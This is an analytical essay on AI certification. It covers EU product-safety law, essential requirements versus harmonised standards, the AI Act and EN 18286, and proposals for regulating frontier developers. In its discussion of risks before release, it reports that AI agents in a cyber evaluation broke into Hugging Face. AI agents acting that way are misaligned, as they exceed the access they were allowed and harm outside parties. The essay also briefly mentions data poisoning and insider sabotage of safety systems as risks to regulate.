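# Whether AI certification should combine essential requirements in law with technical standards

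## Certification and the division of product safety law into goals and standards

Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Buyers and regulators rely on it when they cannot check for themselves. Few people who step into a lift, for example, could judge its brakes. European product safety law divides the work of writing the requirements between legislators and standards bodies. Legislators set the safety result that a product must achieve, in provisions called essential requirements. Standards bodies, in which experts from industry and other interested groups agree documents by consensus, supply the measurements and test methods. The EU has extended this two-tier design from machines and toys to artificial intelligence. It is an open question whether the design can also support the certification of the most capable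 AI models, which change faster than standards bodies usually write standards.

### Certification, testing, auditing and licensing

The standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the field's international vocabulary, defines certification as a type of attestation. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, defines attestation as issuing a statement, after a decision, that something demonstrably fulfils specified requirements. When a maker attests to its own product, the statement is called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party, except when the third party attests to the competence of an assessing body, which is called accreditation. None of these statements is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, and a certificate has legal effect only if a statute gives it one.

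Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, a survey of AI schemes that draws on management research, use "certification" more loosely than ISO does. They include self-certification, in which the applicant is also the certifier. They acknowledge the conflict of interest but think audits and liability rules can sometimes address it. The CE mark, which many products must carry to be sold in the EU, counts as certification in their sense but often not in ISO's, because for many products it rests on the maker's own declaration. The ISO sense is more useful for AI because much of the debate is about whether anyone outside the developer should do the checking.

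Testing is narrower than certification. A test yields a result, such as the force a guard withstood or the number of requests a model refused, but does not establish whether that result is good enough. *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a page from BSI, the British national standards body, lists testing, inspection and certification as separate functions. An audit is one way to gather the evidence for a certificate, and Cihon and colleagues place it at the demanding end of a range that starts with reading the application documents.

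Licensing differs from certification because a licence is a public authority's permission, and the activity is unlawful without it. A legislator can make a certificate a condition of a licence, but much certification is voluntary, and a firm can trade without it. EU product law has mostly avoided licensing. The Council (1985), in which ministers of the member states meet, approved an outline for product directives that generally limited national authorities to spot checks on goods already on the market. Authorities could control goods before sale only in special sectors whose directives called for it.

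Certification gives outsiders information they lack, because an assessor with access can report on attributes that are hard or impossible to observe from outside. Cihon and colleagues identify two kinds. Credence attributes, such as whether an AI system treats groups of users fairly, can be detected only over many observations or at great cost. Potemkin attributes, such as how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release, cannot be detected from outside however long one looks.

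Certification can fail in two ways. In symbol-substance decoupling, an object is certified without meeting the criteria, or meets them and is not certified. Repeated assessment helps, as do independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying on what the applicant provides. In means-ends decoupling, the certificate is accurate, but the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose. For instance, a scheme might require developers to use a dataset with good demographic coverage and keep them on it after better datasets appear. More diligent assessment cannot fix this problem, so the criteria have to be rewritten.

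The best evidence Cihon and colleagues cite on whether certification changes behaviour concerns ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management. Studies found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. These findings are correlations, and part of the apparent benefit may reflect which firms apply. Other studies in the same survey found that firms with higher revenues tend to adopt certification more substantively.

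### From products to whole jurisdictions

Certification can apply to a machine or an AI system, or to the way an organisation runs itself. The second kind is more familiar in business. *What is certification* (2021), published by IAF, a global accreditation association that closed in January 2026, names ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 as the standards people most often associate with certification, and adds ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. Individuals can be certified for their skills, and whole organisations can be certified too. In 2021, a Danish coalition was developing an IT security certificate for organisations that included AI criteria.

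What is certified matters a good deal for AI. A certificate for a particular model becomes outdated when the developer changes the model, while one for the developer's testing process remains valid after the next release. However, a sound process can still produce a dangerous model. Cihon and colleagues recommend that schemes rely on governance criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical criteria as the technology changes. Their recommendation resembles the European split between goals and detail, though it draws on research on companies and not on product law.

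*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than firms or AI projects, for compliance with minimum oversight standards. Domestic regulators would apply the standards and deal with the companies. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal is modelled on existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

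The plan has two clever features. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter the leading laboratories, which eases the fear that inspection would leak the laboratories' technology. A state could also lose its own certificate for failing to enforce the trade rules, so states would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement, whereas they usually have to coordinate to achieve it. But the plan depends on international agreement on minimum standards, so it moves the problem of writing the technical detail to the international level without solving it.

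### How the EU came to separate goals from detail

European lawmakers began with the opposite method, which officials now call the Old Approach, and put every technical and administrative requirement into the legislation itself. The European Commission's official handbook, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), attributes this to national authorities' doubts that firms would be rigorous about health and safety on their own. In some fields, such as measuring instruments, authorities even issued the certificates themselves. Until 1986 such legislation needed the unanimous consent of the member states, which made it very slow to pass. The method survives for food and cars, partly because international agreements constrain the EU in those fields.

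While common rules progressed slowly, national rules continued to keep foreign goods out. A 1983 directive tried to prevent new barriers but did not address existing ones. It required member states to notify one another of draft technical regulations and wait three months before adopting them, or six if anyone objected.

In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the Court of Justice held that a member state could keep out goods lawfully sold in another only if they failed an essential requirement. The European Commission concludes that, since breach of a non-essential rule could never justify a ban, common legislation did not need to contain such rules. The judgment did not settle how to show that a product met the essential requirements, or why an authority should trust goods it had not examined.

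In its resolution of 7 May 1985, the Council turned this reasoning into a legislative method, the New Approach. Directives would contain only essential requirements, and standards organisations would draw up voluntary technical specifications. National authorities would have to presume that a product met the requirements if it was made to a harmonised standard (a European standard written to support the law). A manufacturer that didn't follow the standard would have to prove that its product met the requirements. One stated aim was to "halt the proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product".

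The European Commission counts about 27 directives built on New Approach elements, compared with about 700 traditional directives for industrial products. The 27 cover entire industrial sectors because each addresses a type of hazard across many products. These counts are good evidence that the New Approach requires fewer directives, but they are not evidence of how it affects safety.

Negotiators of the first directives soon found that goals and standards alone did not make governments trust one another's products, so the Global Approach of 1989 and 1990 added a menu of assessment procedures, called modules. These range in strictness from the maker's own control of production, for simple or low-risk goods, to full quality assurance combined with an outside examination of the design. Where a directive requires an outside assessor, member states designate the organizations that may do the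 work, called notified bodies.

By the late 1990s the weak point was implementation. Governments and industry agreed that the accreditation and designation of assessors, the meaning of the CE mark and the policing of goods on sale all needed repair. The EU responded in 2008 with the New Legislative Framework. One regulation gave accreditation and market surveillance a legal basis, and a companion decision supplied model provisions for legislators to copy into later product laws. The framework is now under review. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists it, along with the rules on standardisation and market surveillance, among the laws that the Commission intends to revise as part of a "European product act".

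### A machine guard

*What are Essential Requirements*, a blog post by adamleonsmith on the European system, quotes a goal from the Machinery Directive that people must be able to operate, adjust and maintain the machine "without putting persons at risk". The goal includes no dimensions, so an engineer could not design a guard to keep a worker's hand away from a blade from it alone. A standard for guards gives those dimensions, such as how wide an opening in the mesh may be, given the distance between the mesh and the blade. An inspector can then check the guard with a ruler.

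Suppose a manufacturer replaces the mesh with a light beam that stops the blade whenever a hand breaks it. The mesh measurements no longer apply, but the goal still does. The manufacturer may sell the machine without an amendment to the directive if it can show that the beam protects the worker as the law requires. Suppose instead that a guard meets every measurement in the standard but blocks the operator's view so badly that workers take it off and lose fingers. This is an example of means-ends decoupling, because complying with the standard did not protect the workers.

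The system relies on about 27,000 European standards, of which some 3,650 are harmonised, according to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report.

### Frontier AI as an object of certification

Frontier AI roughly means the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Trager and colleagues instead define it as models trained on broad data at scale to be useful across many tasks, with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety. Legislators tend to prefer a measurable criterion and often set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

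The case for outside checks starts from the risks that Trager and colleagues mention, including biological and chemical agents designed with the help of AI, tailored phishing and propaganda. A model available online has immediate effects across borders, and running a model takes far less computing power than building one, so many actors can use what a few have made. Competition also pushes firms and states to take greater risks. Certification fits the problem because most of the relevant facts are Potemkin attributes, which outsiders cannot verify by examining the product. They can query a released model many times without learning which tests the developer ran before release or what it did about the results.

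Frontier models still fit the European method awkwardly. The European Commission says the New Approach is appropriate only when legislators can distinguish essential requirements from technical specifications, the products are similar enough for common requirements to apply, and the product area or the hazards lend themselves to standardisation. Machine guards easily meet these conditions. A model that writes software, answers medical questions and plans laboratory work is harder to fit under the similarity condition, and people dispute whether its hazards lend themselves to standardisation.

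The EU's AI Act applies the method to "high-risk" AI systems, setting essential requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. adamleonsmith observes that physical products mostly had well-established safety parameters, whereas for AI someone must first decide what "accuracy" or "robustness" means across very different tasks. He links the delays in the AI standards to this difficulty. The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and a code of practice fills much of the role for them that harmonised standards fill elsewhere.

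### The argument in four premises

Supporters of a two-tier design for AI certification can put their case like this:

1. Legislators can word safety goals so that they outlast technical change.
2. Experts can write the technical detail, and revise it, in time to be of use.
3. Following the detail is good evidence of meeting the goal.
4. Public authorities can hold those who write the detail to account.

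If all four premises hold, the technical standards can change while the law stays the same, and a certificate issued against those standards is trustworthy. The 1985 resolution contains a version of each premise, usually as a condition that somebody would have to satisfy.

The Council's rules for wording essential requirements were stricter than the usual description of them as "broad principles" suggests. The requirements had to be precise enough to create enforceable obligations, and certification bodies had to be able to certify products against them "straight away", even without standards. Only a new directive could change them. These demands are in tension, because general wording suits a provision that is hard to amend, but certifiers working without standards need specific wording.

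The argument for leaving technical detail to standards usually assumes only that standards bodies move faster than legislators, and they can do that while still being slow. The average European standard takes six years, and a Commission proposal to change the EU's rules on standard-setting aims for four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The system can still work when standards are late, because a maker without one can ask an independent body to assess its product directly against the goals in law. That assessment then depends on how well the legislators worded those goals.

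A failure of the third premise would do more damage. The Council made the whole system conditional on standards that "offer a guarantee of quality" with regard to the essential requirements. Authorities must presume that a product made to the standard is compliant, so if the standard measures the wrong thing, they must treat unsafe products as compliant until someone rebuts the presumption. A bad standard is also harder to notice than a missing one, because products continue to be certified under it.

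Accountability is a separate premise because the people who write standards, unlike legislators, cannot be voted out. The Council relied on several controls. The Commission would request the standards, and manufacturers, users, consumers and unions would take part in the work. Public authorities remained responsible for safety. They could challenge a certificate or the quality of a standard, and could withdraw a dangerous product from sale whatever its documentation. These controls assume that officials understand the technical detail well enough to dispute it. That is a modest demand for a machine guard, but much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies being assessed.

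## Essential requirements: how general a legal safety goal should be

The case for the two-tier design starts from the claim that legislators can word safety goals so that they outlast technical change. Vague wording lasts longest, but nobody could certify a product against a goal like "be careful". To be useful, a goal must last and still be specific enough that some products would fail it.

### Four kinds of norm

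An essential requirement states the safety result a company must achieve, but not the technical means of achieving it. Unlike an ethical principle, it is legally binding, so a company that misses the result breaks the law. A measurable performance rule also states a result, but adds a number and a way to measure it. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, so a company that uses them complies even if no one is safer. The table gives an example of each kind for the same hazard, a model that helps attackers break into computer systems.

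| Kind of norm | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | AI should benefit people and not harm them | Who has to act, and what happens if they don't |
| Essential requirement | A developer must keep the risk that its models enable serious cyberattacks acceptably low | How much risk is acceptable, and how to achieve and show it |
| Measurable performance rule | A model must refuse 99% of the requests in a named set of attack requests | How the developer gets the model to refuse |
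| Prescriptive rule | A developer must use human feedback to train its models to refuse attack requests | Whether the training works |

The prescriptive example is close to one in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter on how specific the regulation of frontier AI should be. The chapter also contains evidence that such a rule can become outdated. Much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests had relied on human feedback, but by 2024 some research suggested that intervening on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. If a law had made feedback training compulsory a year earlier, developers would have had to keep using the older method.

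Legal requirements range from general to specific, with many degrees in between. A law can require drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, set a limit of 70 miles per hour, or do both. Schuett and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to call a whole regime general or specific, because the right level of generality differs between requirements in the same law and can change over time.

### What Articles 9 and 15 leave open

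Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that develops it, to run a risk management system. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the AI system. The risk that remains after those measures must be judged "acceptable", but the Article does not define an acceptable level or specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, and an assessor or a public authority may later disagree.

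Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The wording is open for good reason, since any single figure would be wrong for most of the systems the Act covers. A system that misses 2% of tumours on medical scans may be good enough if a radiologist also reads every scan, but far too poor if it replaces the radiologist. However, "appropriate" leaves open both the largely technical question of how to measure missed tumours and the non-technical question of how many missed tumours patients should have to bear.

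Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, counted how many requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act address risks specific to AI. They split the articles into single obligations and discarded permissions, duties that fall on the Commission and sentences that only introduce a list. Four raters sorted the remaining 87 requirements. They classed 27 (31%) as addressing an AI-specific source of risk, such as biased training data, 40 as requiring a process and 20 as requiring documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 fell into the process group. Six of the eight in Article 15 addressed AI-specific risks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

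The 31% is a rough figure because the raters were all engineers and AI researchers from one institution, and they agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI. The finding about Article 9 is easier to trust because the article's text plainly describes a process. Process goals also remain useful as technology changes. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the AI-specific requirements do not explicitly cover emergent behaviour, meaning unplanned abilities that appear in training. Under Article 9, a provider that can foresee such behaviour must still deal with it. However, an assessor who checks a process goal may learn only that the process took place.

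Technical standards may close only some of the gaps left by general legal requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, so they should mainly ensure that the measures and thresholds that providers select are "demonstrably appropriate". For risk management, standards should set clear requirements for the process and its outcomes but need not prescribe particular safeguards. Narrower standards, such as those for language or image systems, can be more specific.

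The word "appropriate" therefore remains in the second tier. The legislator leaves the decision to the standards body, which leaves much of it to the provider as long as the provider can justify its choice. A provider with no justification fails, but assessing a justification is much less straightforward than applying a guard standard, which an inspector can do with a ruler.

### The cost of leaving decisions open

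Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives an economic account of when lawmakers should settle a question in advance. He calls a norm a rule if the lawmaker fixes its content before people act, and a standard if a judge or official fixes it afterwards. A general norm such as "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard in his sense. Product law uses the word differently, and a technical standard that specifies dimensions and test methods is much closer to what Kaplow calls a rule.

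Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to do the research and make the choices beforehand. General norms cost more to use. Each company has to work out what the norm means for its own plans, and whoever later judges those plans has to work it out again. A specific rule therefore pays when enough cases come up under it. Let *D* be the cost of drafting the rule at each revision, *N* the number of cases decided before the next revision, and *s* the saving per case from having the rule. The rule is cheaper overall when

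*D* < *N* × *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researching, negotiating and publishing a detailed rule on how to test models for hacking ability costs €3 million. Deciding a case under a general goal costs the developer and the regulator €250,000 between them, mostly for experts and lawyers, compared with €100,000 under the rule. The rule saves €150,000 a case, so it breaks even after 20 cases. If five developers each submit two models a year, there are ten cases a year. The rule then saves €1.5 million, half its cost, if it is out of date after one year, and €6 million if it lasts four years.

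The result is different for machine guards. If a rule costs the same to draft and saves only €2,000 a case, but applies to 1,000 new machine designs a year for ten years, it saves €20 million.

The case for general wording is thus stronger when developers are few and rules need frequent revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, put the number of frontier developers in the United States at only five to ten. But frequent releases can increase the number of cases. If the five developers in the example update their models every month and each update counts as a case, 60 cases arise in a year, and the rule is worth writing even if it lasts only six months. Rapid progress shortens the life of a rule but also increases the number of decisions made under it, so whether it favours general wording depends on what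 the law counts as a case.

The inequality leaves out harm. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a norm if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. If a court or regulator decides this only after a company has acted, the decision can guide only later companies. That may be tolerable for minor defects, but if the first case is a catastrophe, a ruling on what "acceptable" meant comes too late to protect the victims. The model also treats costs as public knowledge, although a developer knows much better than any official what a safety measure would cost it, and has reason to exaggerate.

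Kaplow also distinguishes when a norm's content is decided from how detailed the norm is. Article 9 is detailed, with 18 requirements, but it doesn't settle the central question of how much risk is acceptable. Providers and officials have to answer that case by case, so on this question Article 9 is still a "standard" in Kaplow's sense.

### Starting general and becoming specific

Schuett and colleagues also arrive at general wording, but by different reasoning. They base how specific a requirement should be on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, how much legal certainty companies need, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. To decide whether the legislator, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail, they consider who has the expertise and information, who can revise the text quickly, and whether a higher authority can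 oversee the drafters.

Schuett and colleagues apply the questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed before its 2023 AI summit. One is testing for dangerous capabilities, which had no established best practices in 2024. Results also depended on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to draw out what a model can do. The best techniques differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff know them best. Schuett and colleagues conclude that a law could require adequate testing, name the kinds of capability to look for and involve independent testers, but should not specify the procedure. The law can already be specific about other duties, such as which categories of information developers must report.

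General wording is one of three parts of Schuett and colleagues' proposal. They also want regulators and independent third parties to watch closely how developers interpret the goals. Developers might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before deploying it. Some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Regulators would need the power to correct practices they found inadequate, and governments would have to build up their expertise urgently. The requirements would become more specific as good practice emerged.

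Regulation of nuclear power in the United States moved in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, which burdened operators heavily but failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. From the 1990s, the regulator shifted towards general goals. Schuett and colleagues point out that the starting points differ because the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry, as the military had developed the technology, whereas in AI the companies know more than the regulators.

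The proposal supports only half of the two-tier design, because Schuett and colleagues warn against excessive detail at every level, including voluntary standards. Under their approach, the standards in the second tier would include little detail for some time. A supporter of the design could answer that such standards are still useful. They could begin with criteria for choosing tests, much as the JRC expects for high-risk systems, and add numbers later. But a certificate issued in the meantime would depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

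### The seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues state what their recommendation depends on:

1. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change fast.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
4. Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
5. Regulators have limited expertise and information.
6. Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
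7. Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If someone successfully contests any of these, they accept that a regime with more rules might be better.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's account of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, gives good support for the assumption that risks change fast. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering. Its performance improves with more computing power during use, which a threshold based on training does not measure. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

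The same bill contained a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms". The arrival of o1 did not make that wording outdated, although the bill's specific number aged within months. This is some evidence for the first premise, but it is limited because the bill never became law and no court had to decide what reasonable care meant.

The assumption that developers can cope with uncertainty also looks sound for the largest firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, and a company with such a budget can afford lawyers. The assumption would be poor for small firms that build on those systems, but Schuett and colleagues would apply the regime only to frontier developers.

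Misaligned incentives are a less clear reason to prefer either general goals or specific rules. A company that cuts corners will exploit a general goal by interpreting it in its own favour and a specific rule by following its wording but not its purpose, and Schuett and colleagues admit that they cannot say which is worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan identify a problem that makes the case for general goals somewhat stronger. If a law applies only once a model has a specified dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for it. Under a general duty to keep risk acceptably low, a developer that has not looked cannot show that it has complied.

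The weakest assumption is that regulators can assess safety practices they could not have devised themselves. Schuett and colleagues defend it by arguing that assessing a practice is much easier than devising one, and that regulators have or will soon have some of the necessary expertise. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan still wrote of a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, though this was an informed impression, not a measurement. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the reason given for not having regulators write testing procedures, which is that only the developer's staff know how to draw out a model's full abilities. An official without that knowledge will also struggle to notice when a developer has done this badly.

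Unlike developers, regulators can see several companies' practices side by side. An official who could not design a good test might still ask why one developer omits a test that the other four run. The assumption is therefore plausible for omissions and broken promises, but much less plausible for disputes about whether a sophisticated test was good enough.

### A product goal applied to frontier models

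The durability of a goal also depends on what it is about. Take one worded in the usual manner of product law:

*A model placed on the market must not present an unacceptable risk of serious harm when used for its intended purpose.*

A legal safety goal that applies only to products on the market does not cover a model that a developer uses inside the company before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine such a model making money on the financial markets. The danger would depend partly on the developer's other systems and staff. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, harming an outsider before any release. To cover such cases, the goal has to bind the developer from the time it builds the model.

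A developer may also run many models together as agents, programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing power to train. They also describe a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, paired with a weaker model that has it. Each might pass an assessment alone, but the two together could be dangerous. Under a goal that refers to "a model", the assessor would examine them separately.

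Finally, suppose that an assessor examines the model in March, and by June the developer has retrained it, connected it to new tools and allowed it more computing power for each answer. The extra computing power can make the model more capable without changing the model itself. If the goal applies only at the moment of sale, the March assessment remains formally valid, but a buyer in June can learn little from it.

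A revised goal could read:

*A developer must keep the risk of serious harm from its AI systems, alone or in combination, acceptably low for as long as it develops, uses or supplies them.*

This version covers all three cases. It is broader than the original in what is assessed and over what period, but more specific about who is responsible. It also makes certification harder, because the assessor has to examine how a company behaves over time as well as what a model does in a test.

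The phrases that failed reflect assumptions in product law, the first of which is that the product is finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. Once a drug company has shipped a medicine, little it does afterwards can make that batch more dangerous, but a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. A frontier model that its developer keeps running and changing is more like the bank's product.

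An intended purpose helps an engineer decide which misuse to guard against and how accurate a system needs to be. The maker of a bread slicer, for example, knows roughly what people will put into it. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, and its developer cannot list the future uses that will create hazards. Writing "any purpose" into the law would not help much, because the assessor would have no way to decide which tests to leave out.

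Placement on the market is a convenient time for authorities to check a product, and it works well for goods that can't hurt anyone until they are sold. But some of the risks from frontier AI arise earlier, and some don't come from a model's properties. For example, a foreign state might steal an algorithm that the developer guarded badly, or an insider might sabotage the company's safety systems.

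European law covers some of what happens before and after sale. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life, the JRC expects standards to cover the stages from first design to monitoring in use, and the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, though, the formal assessment still comes before the system is placed on the market, and the duties concern systems meant for the market or for use, so a trading model that its developer kept secret would be hard to fit under these rules.

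Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their illustrative text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, and its duties could then extend to security, staff vetting and internal use. The spending threshold is still a specific rule, and a cheaper way of training models could let a small firm reach the frontier while staying below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the threshold to need revision less often than one based on computing, because companies change more slowly than models. That seems right, but it is a forecast about an industry whose costs have changed quickly.

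### Whether general goals are empty

Even the revised goal contains the words "acceptably low". A critic may say this phrase is empty, or that it hides a choice about how much danger some people should bear for others' benefit.

The Council's demand that certifiers be able to work without standards suggests a way to check whether a legal goal is empty, which is to see whether competent certifiers would reach the same decision using the goal alone. The goal does rule out some conduct, since two competent certifiers would both refuse to certify a developer that had never tested its models for hacking ability, or one that kept supplying a model after learning that it gave working instructions for a nerve agent. But they might well disagree about a developer with thorough tests whose safeguards fail against one determined attacker in a hundred. Such disagreement is rarer over machine guards,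 which engineers have long experience with.

A goal's meaning thus depends partly on its wording and partly on settled practice among the people who apply it. This both supports and weakens the argument made by Schuett and colleagues. They argue that rules would be premature because safety practices are new, but when practices are new, people will also interpret a general goal differently. Their remedy is close oversight, through which regulators would build a shared interpretation case by case. This is feasible with five or ten developers. Without that oversight, each developer would decide for itself what the goal meant.

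The criticism that a general safety goal hides a value choice is largely correct. No test can establish how much risk of a mass poisoning is worth accepting for faster drug research. If the law says only that risk must be "acceptable" and the standards body asks only for a justified threshold, a company makes that choice for everyone else. Legislators can make part of the decision themselves without writing any technical detail. For example, SB 1047 defined critical harms as certain outcomes involving mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the US FRONTIER Act defines acceptable risk.

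A legislator could go further and set a maximum probability for a given harm, such as one in a million per year. That would make the value choice explicit, but nobody can yet measure such a probability for a frontier model, so developers would guess and assessors could not refute their guesses. Legislators would do better to name the harms, place the burden of proof on the developer, give a public official the final decision on what is acceptable, and require that official to publish reasons. None of these provisions would become outdated if developers changed how they build models.

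## Harmonised standards and what a maker gains by following them

Following a harmonised standard, however good, gives a provider a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The first standard cited for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its work consistently meets requirements. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026.

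### From request to citation

The procedure starts when the European Commission sends the standards organisations a request that names the legal requirements to cover and sets a deadline. The Commission made its first AI request in 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and a new one in 2025, after it had become law. It sent both requests to CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations for general and for electrical products. The requested standards cover ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

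Experts from industry, academia and civil society then draft the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings and can point out where a draft departs from the Act, but they do not write the text.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286* dates the start of the enquiry on EN 18286 to 30 October 2025. The committee then revises the draft, and the national bodies vote on the final version. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard had been published. Providers could then follow it, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity.

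A standard meant for citation has an annex, usually labelled ZA, that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The presumption of conformity can extend no further than the requirements the annex lists as covered. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, for example, the annex matches clause 9.5 to the duty to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but lists Article 17(2), which allows small companies to apply quality management in proportion to their size, as "Not covered".

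After a standard is published, the Commission checks its content against the Act. It can cite the standard, decline to cite it, or cite it but exclude part of it from the presumption. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The citation came just under a year after the enquiry opened and more than three years after the first request. The Commission has also proposed letting makers use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is finished, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026).

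### What the presumption changes

The European Commission says the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, a use the Act classes as high-risk, and an authority asks whether its procedure for reporting serious incidents satisfies Article 17. If the company devised its own procedure, it has to explain why that procedure is good enough, but if it follows EN 18286, it only has to show that it does what the relevant clause requires. To find a breach in the second case, the authority needs evidence that the company departed from the clause or that the clause itself falls short of the law.

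So the burden shifts only in part. The provider must still keep records showing that it applied the standard, and an authority that doubts those records can investigate. But the provider no longer has to defend its choice of method, which is often the hardest part when the law uses words like "appropriate".

The presumption also has limits that a buyer could easily miss, since it covers only the articles in the annex and only clauses with binding wording. Compliance with EN 18286 therefore does not show that the hiring software complies with other laws, such as data protection law. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk, even if the system fully complies with the AI Act.

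Authorities and governments can challenge both the company and the standard it follows. Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, a member state or the European Parliament can object that a harmonised standard does not fully satisfy the requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults a committee of national representatives and then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. The EU courts can also review harmonised standards, which the Court of Justice treats as part of EU law.

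Withdrawal ends the presumption, so everyone who relied on it has to show compliance in some other way, although their systems do not automatically become unlawful. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft, therefore warns users to check the Official Journal frequently. If EN 18286 turned out to have a serious gap, the hiring company could keep its procedures but would have to justify them, possibly at short notice.

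Frontier developers cannot yet gain a presumption of conformity for their models by following harmonised standards. Article 40 of the AI Act allows for such standards on the duties for general-purpose models, but the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing concern high-risk systems. Following the code of practice for general-purpose models gives no presumption either, as a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms. This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026.

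### Complying without the standard

Under the enquiry draft of EN 18286, a provider can address each essential requirement with a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard, or its own technical solution. If it chooses either of the last two, it must document and justify its measures and provide objective evidence that it meets the requirement. It must do the same where a harmonised standard covers only part of a requirement.

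The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and develops its own technical solution from an in-depth risk assessment. This solution could well be safer than one based on a general accuracy standard, which might not address how an elderly person falls in a narrow bathroom, or how many false alarms a carer will tolerate before switching the device off. But the company has to persuade an authority of this, whereas a competitor that followed a cited standard could start from the presumption of conformity.

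The law thus lets a developer adopt a safer method before the standards body does, but the developer has a reason to wait. The safer method brings extra work and legal uncertainty, while the older one is presumed lawful as long as the standard remains cited.

### When the Commission writes the detail itself

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications as a fallback. It must first have asked a standards organisation for a harmonised standard. One of four things must then have gone wrong:

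- no organisation accepted the request;
- the standard missed its deadline;
- the standard dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights; or
- the standard did not comply with the request.

A further condition is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirement and the Commission does not expect one within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. The recitals in the 2026 regulation mention no change to these conditions.

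Common specifications give the same presumption as harmonised standards, but a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution meets the requirements to a level "at least equivalent". A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard has to show only that it meets the law. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the common specification or the overlapping part of it.

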